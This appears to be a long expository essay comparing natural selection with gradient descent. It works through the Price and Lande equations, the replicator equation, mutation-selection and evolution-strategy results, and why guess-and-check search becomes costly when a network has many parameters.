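Gradient descent would ideally use the slopes for both points together, which are the averages of the separate slopes. A batch containing only the first point gives slopes that are too steep, and a batch containing only the second gives slopes with the wrong signs. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step based on the second point alone lowers both weights slightly and raises the average loss over the two points from 0.0125 to about 0.0139.

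Batch noise is therefore an error in estimating a direction. Like the error in an opinion poll, it shrinks as the sample grows. A mutation produces a variant rather than an estimate, and how that variant fares helps determine whether the mutation spreads. Training applies each step, error included, without testing whether the error helped. Later batches may correct the error, but only because they give new estimates.

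Batch noise has lasting effects. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that each step follows the loss for its own batch, so the loss landscape changes from step to step. Noise can also push the weights out of some solutions more easily than others, and Meterez and colleagues cite earlier work that used this to study where training can settle. This effect is probably the best argument that gradient descent involves blind variation, but it concerns where the weights can stay, and the gradient still supplies the direction of each step.

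Gradient descent doesn't depend on batch noise the way natural selection depends on mutation. Cohen and colleagues eliminated batch noise in the 2021 experiments by using all their data at every step, and the networks still learned. If mutation stopped, natural selection could continue for a while by sorting existing variants, but it would eventually run out of variation.

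## How natural selection changes a population

Sorting existing variants is enough to change a population, and the Price equation gives the size of the change. Suppose a field has equal numbers of three types of plant, with heights of 1, 2 and 3, so the mean height is 2. The three types leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring per plant, respectively. If offspring match their parents exactly, then one parent of each type will together leave one plant of height 1, two of height 2 and three of height 3. The offspring's mean height is 14/6, or about 2.33.

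The equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, arrives at the same number from a covariance:

change in mean trait = Cov(W, z) / W̄ + E(W Δz) / W̄

Here *z* is the trait, *W* is the number of offspring, W̄ is the mean of *W*, and Δ*z* is the average difference between a parent's offspring and the parent. E is an average over the parents. The covariance is the mean of *z* × *W* minus the mean of *z* times the mean of *W*. Height times number of offspring is 1, 4 and 9 for the three types, with a mean of 4.67, and subtracting 2 × 2 leaves 0.67. Dividing by W̄, which is 2, gives a rise of 0.33 in mean height. The second term is zero because offspring match their parents. If poor soil made every offspring 0.1 shorter than its parent, that term would be −0.1 and mean height would rise by only 0.23.

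The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derives the Price equation just by rearranging the definition of a change in an average (*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, 2025). The equation therefore holds for any population, but you can't predict anything with it without the numbers of offspring.

### From covariance to slope

A covariance is a slope multiplied by a variance. Dividing each plant's offspring by the mean gives relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of height. The variance in height is 0.67, and 0.5 × 0.67 is again 0.33. The slope of 0.5 is the selection gradient. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, uses this step to get from Price's covariance to the equation that Russell Lande introduced for several traits at once:

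Δz̄ = Gβ

β is the list of selection gradients, each measuring how relative fitness changes with one trait while the others stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. It records how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits offspring tend to inherit together. If only half the variance in the plants' height were heritable, the mean would rise by half as much.

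Lande's equation looks a lot like gradient descent, with β in place of the gradient and G in place of the learning rate. But the learning rate is a single number that treats every direction alike, whereas G can turn a population away from the steepest slope. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the version for two traits, in which the change in the first is

V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂

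where V₁ is the first trait's genetic variance and V₁₂ is the genetic covariance between the two. Suppose selection on wolves favours longer legs, with a gradient of 0.1, and lighter bodies, with a gradient of −0.2. Let each trait have a genetic variance of 1, and let the covariance be 0.8 because many of the same genes affect both. Leg length then changes by 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06. The wolves' legs get shorter although selection favours longer ones, because lighter wolves tend to have shorter legs. Plain gradient descent with the same slopes would lengthen the legs.

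The equation depends on assumptions about inheritance. According to Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, the usual models assume that many genes affect each trait and trait values follow a normal distribution. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, objects that the single-trait version relies heavily on a normal distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe. Predictions over many generations also assume that G and β stay the same. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* argues that G can't remain stable for tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection, because mutation and chance reorient it unpredictably.

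The equation has nevertheless done fairly well in at least one demanding test. In *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023) kept three populations of about 10,000 nematode worms for 50 generations, raising the salt concentration for the first 35 and then holding it constant. They tracked body size and six traits that describe how the worms move. Measurements on the ancestral worms predicted the overall direction of evolution, but some individual traits did not evolve in the direction selection favoured, and the three populations did not always respond in the same way. About three quarters of the ancestors' genetic variation in salty conditions lay along one combination of traits, which only partly matched the direction of selection.

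### Fisher's theorem and the rising forest

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, applies the same reasoning to fitness itself. According to the theorem, the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes directly, through gene frequencies, equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variance that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. The variance in the plants' relative fitness is 0.17, so if all of it is additive genetic variance, mean offspring number rises by 17%, from 2 to 2.33.

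Fisher's theorem holds each gene's average effect constant, but in real populations these effects often change. In a forest where tall trees shade their neighbours, for example, a tall tree might leave 4 − 2*p* offspring and a short one 3 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of tall trees. A tall tree always leaves one more offspring than a short one, so tall trees spread, but mean fitness is 3 − *p*, which falls from 3 to 2 as they take over. When half the trees are tall, one round of selection raises their share to 60%. With fitnesses held constant, this would raise mean fitness by 0.1, as the theorem requires, but the extra shade lowers it by 0.2, so it falls from 2.5 to 2.4.

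*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) reports that Fisher denied ever writing about the evolution of mean fitness as a whole. Price and Warren Ewens accepted that Fisher was trying to isolate a cause but disputed how he defined it. Frank thinks both views are useful, and compares Fisher's method to gradient descent, which also calculates the effect of changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the forest's mean fitness a loss function that evolution reliably improves.

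### A slope that no organism computes

In the field of plants, relative fitness rose by 0.5 for each unit of height. A biologist can find this slope by plotting each plant's number of offspring against its height and fitting a line. The population moves up the slope without any plant measuring it, because taller plants contribute more to the next generation.

Genes change in frequency the same way. Frank shows that the change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between carrying it and relative fitness. In the earlier wolf example, this covariance was about 0.04, which raised the share of long-legged wolves from 10% to 14%. Frank describes natural selection as "implicitly" back-propagating reproductive success to genes. It is only implicit because selection has no record of operations to trace backwards. A gene spreads because its carriers left more young on average, so a useless gene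 that often occurs alongside a useful one will spread too, until something separates them.

Selection also needs variants that differ in the right direction. If every plant had a height of 2, height could not evolve until a mutation produced a taller or shorter plant, however much an extra unit of height would help. Gradient descent doesn't need variants, because it can calculate the slopes for *a* and *b* from a single pair of values.

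Natural selection also can't guide a population where the fitness slope is zero, meaning that small genetic changes don't affect fitness. Frank describes a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which each genotype is a string of 20 bits and only one string has high fitness. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and a string that nearly matches is no fitter than any other that fails. But if individuals try random changes to their own strings during their lives, those that start closer to the target find it more often and leave more offspring. This gives the population a fitness slope to climb, even though individuals pass on only the strings they were born with.

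### The replicator equation as gradient ascent

The link with gradients becomes exact in the replicator equation, which tracks the share *pᵢ* of each type in a large population:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here *fᵢ* is the type's fitness and *f̄* is the population's mean fitness. Suppose three types have shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3. The mean fitness is 1.5, so the shares change at rates of −0.3, +0.15 and +0.15. Ordinary gradient ascent on mean fitness, constrained to keep the shares adding up to one, would change them in the proportions −1, 0 and +1. The middle type's share would not change, because ordinary gradient ascent ignores how common each type is.

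The replicator equation also follows a gradient, but under a different measure of distance. The Fisher metric, which biologists also call the Shahshahani metric, divides each squared change in a share by the share itself:

squared distance = sum of (change in pᵢ)² / pᵢ

With two types, going from 1% to 2% is therefore about five times as far as going from 50% to 51%. The replicator equation gives the small change that raises mean fitness the most among all changes of the same length under this measure. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives the equation this way for fixed fitnesses and shows that mean fitness then increases. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) proves a version for continuous traits without mutation. Mathematicians call gradient ascent under this measure the natural gradient, and some machine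 learning methods use it deliberately.

When fitness depends on the shares, the result needs a further condition. According to a theorem in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), the population climbs a function if the fitnesses are that function's slopes. In the forest, that function can be the share of tall trees, so the population climbs it while mean fitness falls. In a population playing rock-paper-scissors, where each type beats one rival and loses to another, no such function exists and the shares can circle indefinitely.

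We can't tell from these results how the steps come about. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs has the same form as one round of selection. If a detective starts with three equally likely suspects, and the evidence is twice as likely if the second is guilty as if the first is, and three times as likely if the third is, their probabilities of guilt become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The three plant types have the same shares after one generation, but the detective's probabilities change without any reproduction. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats such results as mathematical facts that happen to model evolution, not facts about natural selection itself.

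Selection also climbs a gradient in the space of population shares, while training descends one in the space of a single network's parameters. Under the replicator equation, a type whose share is zero stays at zero, so the equation describes only how the shares of existing types change. New types require mutation, and whether small random mutations would average out to a gradient step is a separate question with its own proofs.

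### Frank's common law

Frank has proposed a single formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force *f* is the slope of performance. The metric *M* stretches or shrinks movement in different directions, the bias *b* includes effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is noise. Under natural selection, *M* is the covariance matrix of the population's traits and *f* is the slope from a regression of fitness on those traits, which gives Lande's equation. In plain gradient descent, *M* is the learning rate and *f* is the gradient at a single point, with the sign reversed if the goal is to lower a loss. As a population clusters more tightly around one point, the regression slope approaches the gradient there.

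Strong selection uses up variation in the direction it favours, which slows further progress until mutation or another process restores that variation. CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples candidates around a central point and learns from their scores, adjusts the spread of its samples to avoid a similar slowdown.

Frank calls the law a universal mathematical structure and doesn't offer it as a hypothesis about mechanism. It uses the values of *M* and *f*, regardless of how they were produced. He also notes that when nobody can calculate the gradient, one has to test parameter combinations and measure how they perform. So his formula can be right about everything it covers even though guessing and calculating are different methods.

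Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, goes further and treats evolution as a learning algorithm of unknown type. If a population's spread is as random as its mean and overall variance allow, its covariance matrix can serve as a measure of distance, and Lande's equation becomes gradient ascent under that measure. Whether evolution then resembles stochastic gradient descent, the natural gradient or Adam (a widely used training method that rescales each parameter's steps) depends on how the measure relates to noise in the gradient. Nobody has measured that noise directly, so the comparison with any particular training algorithm is still a conjecture.

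### Is mutation blind?

The variants that selection acts on arise by mutation, which biologists call random. They mean that the likelihood of a mutation is "independent of its specific value to the organism", as Richard Lenski and John Mittler put the standard view. Some mutations can still be more likely than others. Biologists have largely rejected the traditional alternative, Lamarckism, in which organisms respond to their surroundings with beneficial changes that their offspring inherit.

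Vasylenko and Livnat (2026), in *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution*, argue for a third option, in which information built up in the genome over generations makes some useful mutations more likely, without the organism sensing what it needs. Their main evidence comes from earlier measurements of new mutations. The haemoglobin S mutation, which protects against malaria but causes sickle-cell anaemia in people who inherit two copies, arose more often in sub-Saharan Africans than in northern Europeans. It also arose more often in the gene where it gives protection than in a related gene where it does not. A second study found a similar pattern for a mutation that protects against a form of sleeping sickness. Vasylenko and Livnat also cite evidence that genes that work together are more likely to fuse, perhaps because the cell brings them close together when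 it uses them.

Vasylenko and Livnat's simulation shows how such a process could work in principle. Each genome is a string of bits, and its fitness is the share of a long list of logical conditions it satisfies. One version copies the best genomes and flips a few random bits. The other trains a small neural network only on the surviving genomes, without access to the fitness function, and uses it to produce the next generation. The random version did better for the first few generations, but the network version overtook it after five to seven and stayed ahead until progress levelled off. Vasylenko and Livnat call the model unrealistic and intend it only to show that the third option is coherent.

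The standard reply is that unequal mutation rates don't make mutation responsive to need. The chemistry of DNA, its surroundings in the genome and the cell's repair machinery all affect how often a given change occurs, and a change may happen to be common where it is useful. Two mutations are also a small sample for revising a general principle. Vasylenko and Livnat point out that selection would barely favour a gene that raised the rate of only one rare mutation. They conclude that existing theory can't explain the measurements, but this is also a reason to want many more measurements before accepting their explanation.

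Even if they are right, natural selection remains guess-and-check search, because in their account selection is still the only source of feedback on how well an organism suits its environment. Mutations would be informed guesses, like the code edits a language model proposes, and survival would still have to test them.

### What training has no counterpart for

Several parts of evolution have no real equivalent in gradient descent, whichever account of mutation is correct. One is sexual recombination, which mixes genes from two parents. Frank explains that it changes how often combinations of genes occur, but not how often each gene occurs. It puts each gene into many different bodies, which can separate useful genes from useless ones, but it also breaks up good combinations. Vasylenko and Livnat regard its role as an open problem, since sex has drawbacks and yet species that never exchange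 genes don't appear to last.

An ordinary training run has no equivalent of sexual recombination because it involves only one network. Averaging two separately trained networks is a poor substitute, because the result can have a higher loss than either original. The nearest equivalent may be dropout, which switches off random nodes during training so that the rest have to work in changing combinations. Vasylenko and Livnat say that a theory of sexual recombination helped motivate dropout. But dropout works within one network, and the gradient still determines how the weights change.

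Genetic drift is change in a population caused by luck in which organisms survive and reproduce. If one haploid organism in ten carries a mutation with no effect on fitness, the mutation has a one-in-ten chance of eventually spreading to the whole population and otherwise disappears. Like batch noise, drift comes from sampling. But a later batch can correct an error in the estimated slope, while a lost variant can return only through mutation or migration.

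Fitness can also depend on the other organisms present, as it did for the trees. In ordinary training, other networks don't affect the loss for given parameters and data. Developers can create such dependence by training networks against each other in a game, but it comes from the training set-up, not gradient descent.

A population can follow its slope correctly and still die out. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a species whose ideal trait value keeps shifting as the climate changes. The species evolves in the right direction but lags behind. If the lag grows too large, even the best-adapted members leave too few offspring to sustain the population. The species can still evolve at that point, because evolution depends on differences in fitness between individuals and not on how many offspring they leave in total. A network with a high loss, by contrast, doesn't disappear, and the next training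 step starts from its current weights.

A population can split into several species that no longer interbreed, each adapting to its own conditions. Gradient descent does not split one model into several by itself, though developers can copy a model and train the copies on different data.

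## Whether random mutation and selection average out to gradient descent

Mutation and selection can work on a single network, without a population. A program adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss again. It keeps any change that lowers the loss and occasionally keeps one that raises it, less often the larger the rise. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that if the random changes are small enough, the weights move down the gradient on average, although the program never calculates the gradient.

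### Why the average move points downhill

The program draws a separate random number for each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ is the typical size of these numbers. It keeps a change that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), so a higher β makes it less likely to keep such a change. Physicists have used this rule, called the Metropolis rule, to simulate particles since the 1950s. In their simulations, a low β corresponds to a high temperature.

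Every mutation has an equally likely opposite, which adds the same numbers with their signs reversed. The proof compares the two:

1. If a small mutation ε raises the loss by ΔL, its opposite lowers the loss by about ΔL.
2. The program always keeps the opposite mutation. It keeps ε itself with a probability of about 1 − βΔL.
3. The average move over the pair is therefore −½βΔL × ε, which points away from the mutation that raised the loss.
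4. ΔL is roughly the sum of every weight's slope times its change. The average move for one weight multiplies this sum by that weight's own change. Products of two different weights' changes average to zero, because the draws are independent, and the square of the weight's own change averages σ².

The result is

average move = −(βσ²/2) × ∇L(θ)

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

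In the two-parameter model, *a* and *b* start at 1 with slopes of −16 and −8. If σ is 0.01 and β is 1, the learning rate is 0.00005, so mutations raise *a* by 0.0008 and *b* by 0.0004 on average. A single mutation typically changes each of them by about 0.01, up or down. Gradient descent took *a* from 1 to 1.8 in one step. Mutation would need about 1,000 attempts to cover that distance if the slopes stayed the same, and by then chance would have spread *a* by about 0.3 in either direction. Making the rule stricter reduces this spread, but making the mutations ten times smaller doesn't, because the program then needs 100,000 attempts.

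Whitelam and colleagues also analysed the strictest version, which never keeps a rise in loss. Its average move is

−(σ/√(2π)) × ∇L(θ)/|∇L(θ)|

where |∇L(θ)| is the length of the gradient. Dividing by the length keeps the direction but removes the steepness, so the average move is about 0.4σ long on a gentle slope and on a cliff. This is because the program now checks only whether the loss rose, and ignores by how much. In the example, *a* would rise by 0.0036 and *b* by 0.0018, still in the ratio of two to one. With this rule, smaller mutations do make individual runs less noisy.

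### The check on real networks

To test the proof, Whitelam and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave, once by gradient descent and many times by mutation from the same starting weights. For one network, with a single hidden layer and 90 weights, they kept only mutations that didn't raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging the weights over 100 runs produced essentially the same network as gradient descent.

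The version that sometimes keeps mutations that raise the loss was much noisier. With β set to 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and the match appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs. Larger mutations also weakened the match. When mutations exceeded a certain size, the networks still learned but no longer followed gradient descent even on average, and with even larger mutations they stopped learning.

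The networks were tiny by current standards. The proof applies to any network design, but how small a mutation has to be probably depends on the design and the task. The proof also treats the loss as a fixed function of the weights, so it doesn't cover random batches.

### Evolution strategies

The mutating program learns little from each trial, because it reduces the result to a decision to keep or discard. Evolution strategies (ES) use the scores themselves. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that makes *n* noisy copies of the network, scores each one, and then updates the original:

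θ′ = θ + α × (1/nσ) × sum of Fᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise for copy *i*, σ scales that noise before the algorithm adds it to the parameters, Fᵢ is the copy's score, and α sets the step size. Noise that came with a higher score therefore counts for more in the step.

This estimates the gradient because each copy's score is the sum of two parts. The first is the original network's score, which is the same for every copy, so multiplying it by noise that averages to zero contributes nothing on average. The second is the change that the noise caused, which is roughly σ times the slopes times the noise. Multiplying this change by the noise again and dividing by σ leaves the slopes, by the same cancellation as in step 4.

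Salimans and colleagues tested each perturbation together with its opposite, which makes the estimate less noisy. Two such pairs are enough to show the method at work on the two-parameter model, using losses in place of scores:

| Noise added to a and b | Loss | Loss with opposite noise | Estimated slopes for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 and −0.01 | 15.92 | 16.08 | −8 and +8 |
| +0.01 and +0.01 | 15.76 | 16.24 | −24 and −24 |
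| Average of the two pairs | | | −16 and −8 |

For each pair, dividing the difference between the two losses by 0.02 gives the slope in that direction, and the sign of each parameter's noise sets the sign of its estimate. The first pair gives *b* a slope with the wrong sign. The average matches the values from calculus exactly, but only because the errors from these two directions happen to cancel. With random directions, it would take many pairs to get close to those values.

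Several fields arrived at this estimator separately. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that ES with opposite pairs is identical to the two-point zeroth-order method if both use the same objective and noise, and raw score differences. The estimator also resembles the equations in the previous section. According to *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026), the average ES step is a covariance matrix times a slope, as in Lande's equation.

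Unless the noise is tiny, ES follows the slope of the average score of all the noisy copies around the current parameters, not the slope of the score itself. Salimans and colleagues describe this average as a blurred version of the original objective. Blurring can create a slope where there was none. Suppose a network with one weight scores 1 if the weight is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 0, the slope of the score is zero, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. But if σ is 1, about 16% of the noisy copies score 1, and raising the weight to 0.1 increases this to about 18%, which gives ES a slope it can follow.

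The size of the network affects how closely the blurred slope matches the true one. A perturbation changes every parameter, so its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, *d*. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that for a broad class of objectives, the ES update converges to the true gradient as *d* grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. If σ shrinks too slowly, the update diverges.

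ES only partly fits the definition of guess-and-check search. It makes candidates blindly and scores them all, but it keeps none of them. Instead, it blends their noise, weighted by how well each piece scored, into a new, untested network.

### A theorem about selection in general

The Metropolis rule comes from physics, and no animal lives or dies by it. A more general theorem, which defenders of the comparison with evolution often cite, needs only a rule under which a fitter mutant never has a lower chance of winning. Its other assumptions are:

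- each genome has a fixed fitness score
- a genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length
- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction
- one parent competes with one mutant at a time
- organisms don't exchange genes

In this model, a parent produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the ancestor of all later generations. If the copy wins, the contest repeats with a new mutant. A step is complete when a mutant wins.

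The proof splits each mutation into a part along the gradient of fitness and a sideways part perpendicular to it. Every mutation has an equally likely counterpart with the same uphill part and the opposite sideways part. Because tiny sideways changes don't affect fitness, the two have the same chance of beating their parent, so the sideways parts cancel. Uphill mutations beat their parents more often than the matching downhill ones, so the average step points straight up the gradient.

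The theorem extends to larger populations if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next arises. The chance that a mutation spreads then replaces the chance that it wins. Real populations carry many mutations at once, and in an asexual population these compete as parts of whole genomes, so the argument fails.

Recombination can avoid this problem. If genes mix thoroughly, each mutation eventually spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. If the mutations are also too small to affect one another's chances of spreading, then each one that spreads points toward higher fitness on average, and so does their sum. This is a sketch of a proof, and it assumes that the population never splits into species.

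Defenders of the theorem acknowledge that none of these assumptions is wholly true of living things. Genomes are strings of discrete letters. Mutation also favours some directions over others, which would tilt the average step away from the gradient. If fitness depends on the rest of the population, as it did in the forest, the gradient changes as the population evolves. Defenders compare this to training a network against copies of itself.

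Critics also question whether the model describes biological selection. In biology, fitness is the expected number of descendants, and selection means that some organisms leave more than others. The theorem instead treats fitness as a score attached to a genome, and exactly one line survives each contest. Defenders reply that Darwin's contemporaries used "fitness" in roughly the theorem's sense, to mean how well an organism suits its surroundings.

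Two other derivations start from population genetics. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic showed that evolutionary algorithms based on an established model of how mutations spread become equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limit. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) considers Whitelam and colleagues' result mathematically sound but "scientifically inert" for biologists, because its acceptance rule and notion of temperature come from physics.

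Grimmer instead follows a small group within an asexual population. If the group is tightly clustered, its variance acts as the learning rate, much as in Lande's equation. But mutation keeps adding variance, which would make the learning rate rise indefinitely. To prevent this, the simulation picks a random subgroup each generation and follows only that. The subgroup's average differs from the whole group's by chance, which adds noise to the step:

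variance of the noise = variance added by mutation − increase in the learning rate

With a constant learning rate, every step therefore has as much noise as mutation adds. Gradient descent accurately simulates an evolving lineage only if a programmer adds this noise.

### Mutation noise and batch noise

Critics of the theorem object that batch noise in stochastic gradient descent has a different pattern from random mutation. In the two-weight network, one data point gave slopes of −0.32 and −0.2, and the other gave 0.08 and 0.05. In both cases the slope for *w1* is 1.6 times the slope for *w2*, so either batch raises both weights or lowers both. A random mutation has a 50% chance of raising one weight and lowering the other.

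In a starker case from the critics, two weights have slopes that average to zero over all the data but always share the same sign on any one example. Stochastic gradient descent therefore moves the two weights up or down together. In the theorem's model, selection depends only on average fitness, which is flat along both weights, so they drift independently.

Defenders answer that a more detailed model of evolution would produce correlated noise too. Suppose dry years favour plants with deep roots and thick leaves, and wet years favour shallow roots and thin leaves. Root depth and leaf thickness would then rise and fall together from year to year, even if neither combination is better in the long run. Grimmer includes this effect by letting the fitness function change every generation, much as the loss changes with every batch. Evolution strategies can do the same by scoring all the noisy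 copies on one random batch, so that the update follows that batch's gradient on average.

This is a good answer to the objection about the pattern of the noise. But mutation still adds noise on top of the noise from changing conditions, and gradient descent has nothing like the noise from mutation.

### Step length and symmetry

Another objection is that the two processes may take steps of different lengths. In plain gradient descent, doubling the slope doubles the step. The theorem guarantees only the step's direction, and its length depends on the selection rule, as the strictest acceptance rule shows. Critics say the two processes therefore can't be called equivalent. Defenders consider the difference minor because the optimizers developers use, such as Adam, also change the length of the step.

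The mathematics partly settles this. Whitelam and colleagues calculated that steps are proportional to the slope whenever β is finite, and similar reasoning covers any rule in which the chance of winning changes gradually around equal fitness. The exceptions are rules in which that chance jumps suddenly, such as "keep it only if it is no worse". But Adam is a poor defence of the stronger claim, because developers choose between optimizers for their effects on how fast a network trains and sometimes on which solution it reaches.

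The most damaging objection is that the theorem, though correct, may show little. Mutations in the model are equally likely in every direction, so only the fitness function can distinguish one direction from another. Over a tiny distance, any smooth function is effectively a uniform slope, with a single steepest direction. Unless the average step is zero, it must point along that direction or directly against it.

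A very bad search method would therefore also pass. A program that kept 51% of the mutations that lower the loss and 49% of those that raise it would, on average, move exactly down the gradient, though only a fiftieth as far as a program that kept all the improvements and no other mutations. Defenders reply that systematic movement along the gradient still links the two processes more closely than the fact that both are local and random. That is fair, but almost any method that prefers better candidates to worse ones has the same link to gradient descent, so the link explains little about how any of them works.

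### Larger steps, and populations that split

All of these results concern tiny steps, whereas practical gradient descent often takes steps large enough to raise the loss. At realistic step sizes, the two methods differ because a gradient step depends only on the slope at the starting point, while a guess-and-check step depends on the loss where the mutation lands and so also reflects how the loss curves along the way.

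For example, suppose the loss is zero at the bottom of two valleys, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with a curvature of 100. The slope is zero at both, so gradient descent would stay at either. If σ is 0.1, noisy copies around the first bottom have an average loss of 0.005, and copies around the second have an average loss of 0.5. Evolution strategies would therefore rate the first, wider valley much higher. Kucharavy and colleagues relate this to a finding from simulated evolution, in which high mutation rates favour genomes that tolerate mutation over those with the highest peak fitness. Large mutations can also carry a population across a gap between two peaks, although *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* notes that overly large mutations reduce fitness.

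The two-weight network is an extreme case. With both weights at zero, the slopes are zero and gradient descent never moves. But a mutation that takes both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.48, and so does one that takes both to −0.1. A small mutation from zero helps whenever it gives both weights the same sign, and about half of them do. A program that keeps improvements will soon leave the starting point and can reach a loss of zero, perhaps with both weights near 0.7 or both near −0.7.

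These two outcomes are equally likely, so the weights averaged over many runs stay at zero, exactly as they do under gradient descent. Every individual run learns, but a network with the averaged weights never does. When Whitelam and colleagues used the strictest rule, the average network performed well, but in that case the individual runs fluctuated around a single path.

This is also the core of the dispute about species. A critic of the theorem argued that a population spread over the loss surface of a large network would quickly split into many branches, particularly at saddle points, and come to resemble a collection of training runs. If the theorem rules this out by assumption, the critic thought, it has little relevance to training. The theorem's defender replied that species formation is one of the clearest differences between evolution and gradient descent, so leaving it out makes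 the model more like training.

Both points seem right, but they apply to different claims. Each branch may behave like a noisy training run, which is what the defender needs, but the population as a whole doesn't. Mixing genes won't necessarily keep the population from splitting, either. Crossing a network whose weights are both 0.7 with one whose weights are both −0.7 can produce offspring with one of each, which have a loss of about 2, four times the loss at the start. Grimmer's account supports this distinction between branch and population, because a single lineage follows noisy gradient ascent, while recovering the whole population takes many lineages, each weighted by its accumulated fitness.

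### What an average leaves out

Equality on average means that random mutation and selection move in the same average direction as gradient descent. This supports Buckman's view that backpropagation calculates the kind of update that natural selection makes, at least where fitness is fixed and mutations are small and equally likely in every direction.

A single run can stray far from the average direction. In the two-parameter example, the average rise in *b* was 0.0004 and the typical mutation was 0.01. A program would have to test about 625 mutations from the same point before the average was as large as its margin of error, and the problem grows with the number of parameters. Grimmer found a severe case on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow, curving ridge that leads to a peak. The ridge limited the learning rate to about 0.000003, while mutation added a variance of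 0.0001 at every step, so selection had almost no effect and the lineage wandered more or less at random. A version based on Adam, which allowed more variation along the ridge than across it, made much better progress.

Variation between runs can also be useful. Whitelam and colleagues point out that if the average loss over many mutating networks equals the loss under gradient descent, some of those networks must be doing better. An algorithm that regularly replaces the worst networks with copies of the best can take advantage of this. It no longer follows the average, so the theorem doesn't describe it.

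The proofs also don't cover where each method gets its information. Whitelam and colleagues' derivation doesn't use the network's design, so the result holds for every design. The mutating program uses only the loss before and after each change, so it would work just as well if the network's internals were hidden, but backpropagation would not work at all.

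## What guessing costs when there are many parameters

A method that uses only scores can move in the same average direction as gradient descent, but it needs more trials as the network grows. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a small random change usually barely changes the loss.

### How much of a random step points downhill

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A small step changes the loss by roughly the length of the gradient times the length of the step times their overlap. With two parameters, the overlap between a random step and the gradient has an average size of about 0.64, so either the step or its opposite usually lowers the loss fairly well.

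This gets worse as the number of parameters, *d*, grows. Take *d* directions at right angles to one another, one of which is the gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of a step's overlaps with all of them add up to 1. A random step favours none of them, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the typical overlap is about 1/√*d*. For large *d*, its average size is about 0.8/√*d*:

| Parameters | Average overlap with the gradient |
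|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 0.0008 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025 |

With a billion parameters, a random direction is on average about 0.0014 degrees from perpendicular to the gradient. A small step forward or backward along it, whichever lowers the loss, lowers it about one forty-thousandth as much as a step of the same length against the gradient.

Random steps also have to be shorter, because the loss curves upwards as the parameters move. Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, gives a rough derivation. If a step of length *s* has an overlap of *c* with the downhill direction, then

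change in loss ≈ −c|g|s + hs²

where |*g*| is the length of the gradient and *h* measures the curvature. The best step length is *c*|*g*|/2*h*, which lowers the loss by *c*²|*g*|²/4*h*. For gradient descent, *c* is 1. For a random direction, *c*² averages 1/*d*, so the average improvement is 1/*d* of what gradient descent achieves. With a billion parameters, it would take roughly a billion random steps, all of the ideal length and all with the right sign, to match one ideal gradient step. Yom considers this price unpayable.

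Random search over the whole range of parameter values would take far more guesses than trying small random steps from the current position, where the number of guesses grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, *d*. If a good solution needs each of 100 parameters to be in the right half of its range, a random draw has about one chance in 10³⁰ of success, and each extra parameter halves that chance.

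### Estimating every slope at once

A program can use scores to measure the slopes instead of accepting or rejecting random steps. Nudging each of *d* weights in turn takes *d* + 1 evaluations and gives nearly exact slopes, but the program can't take a full gradient step until it has tested every weight. Evolution strategies change all the weights at once, so a single pair of opposite perturbations gives an estimate of every slope.

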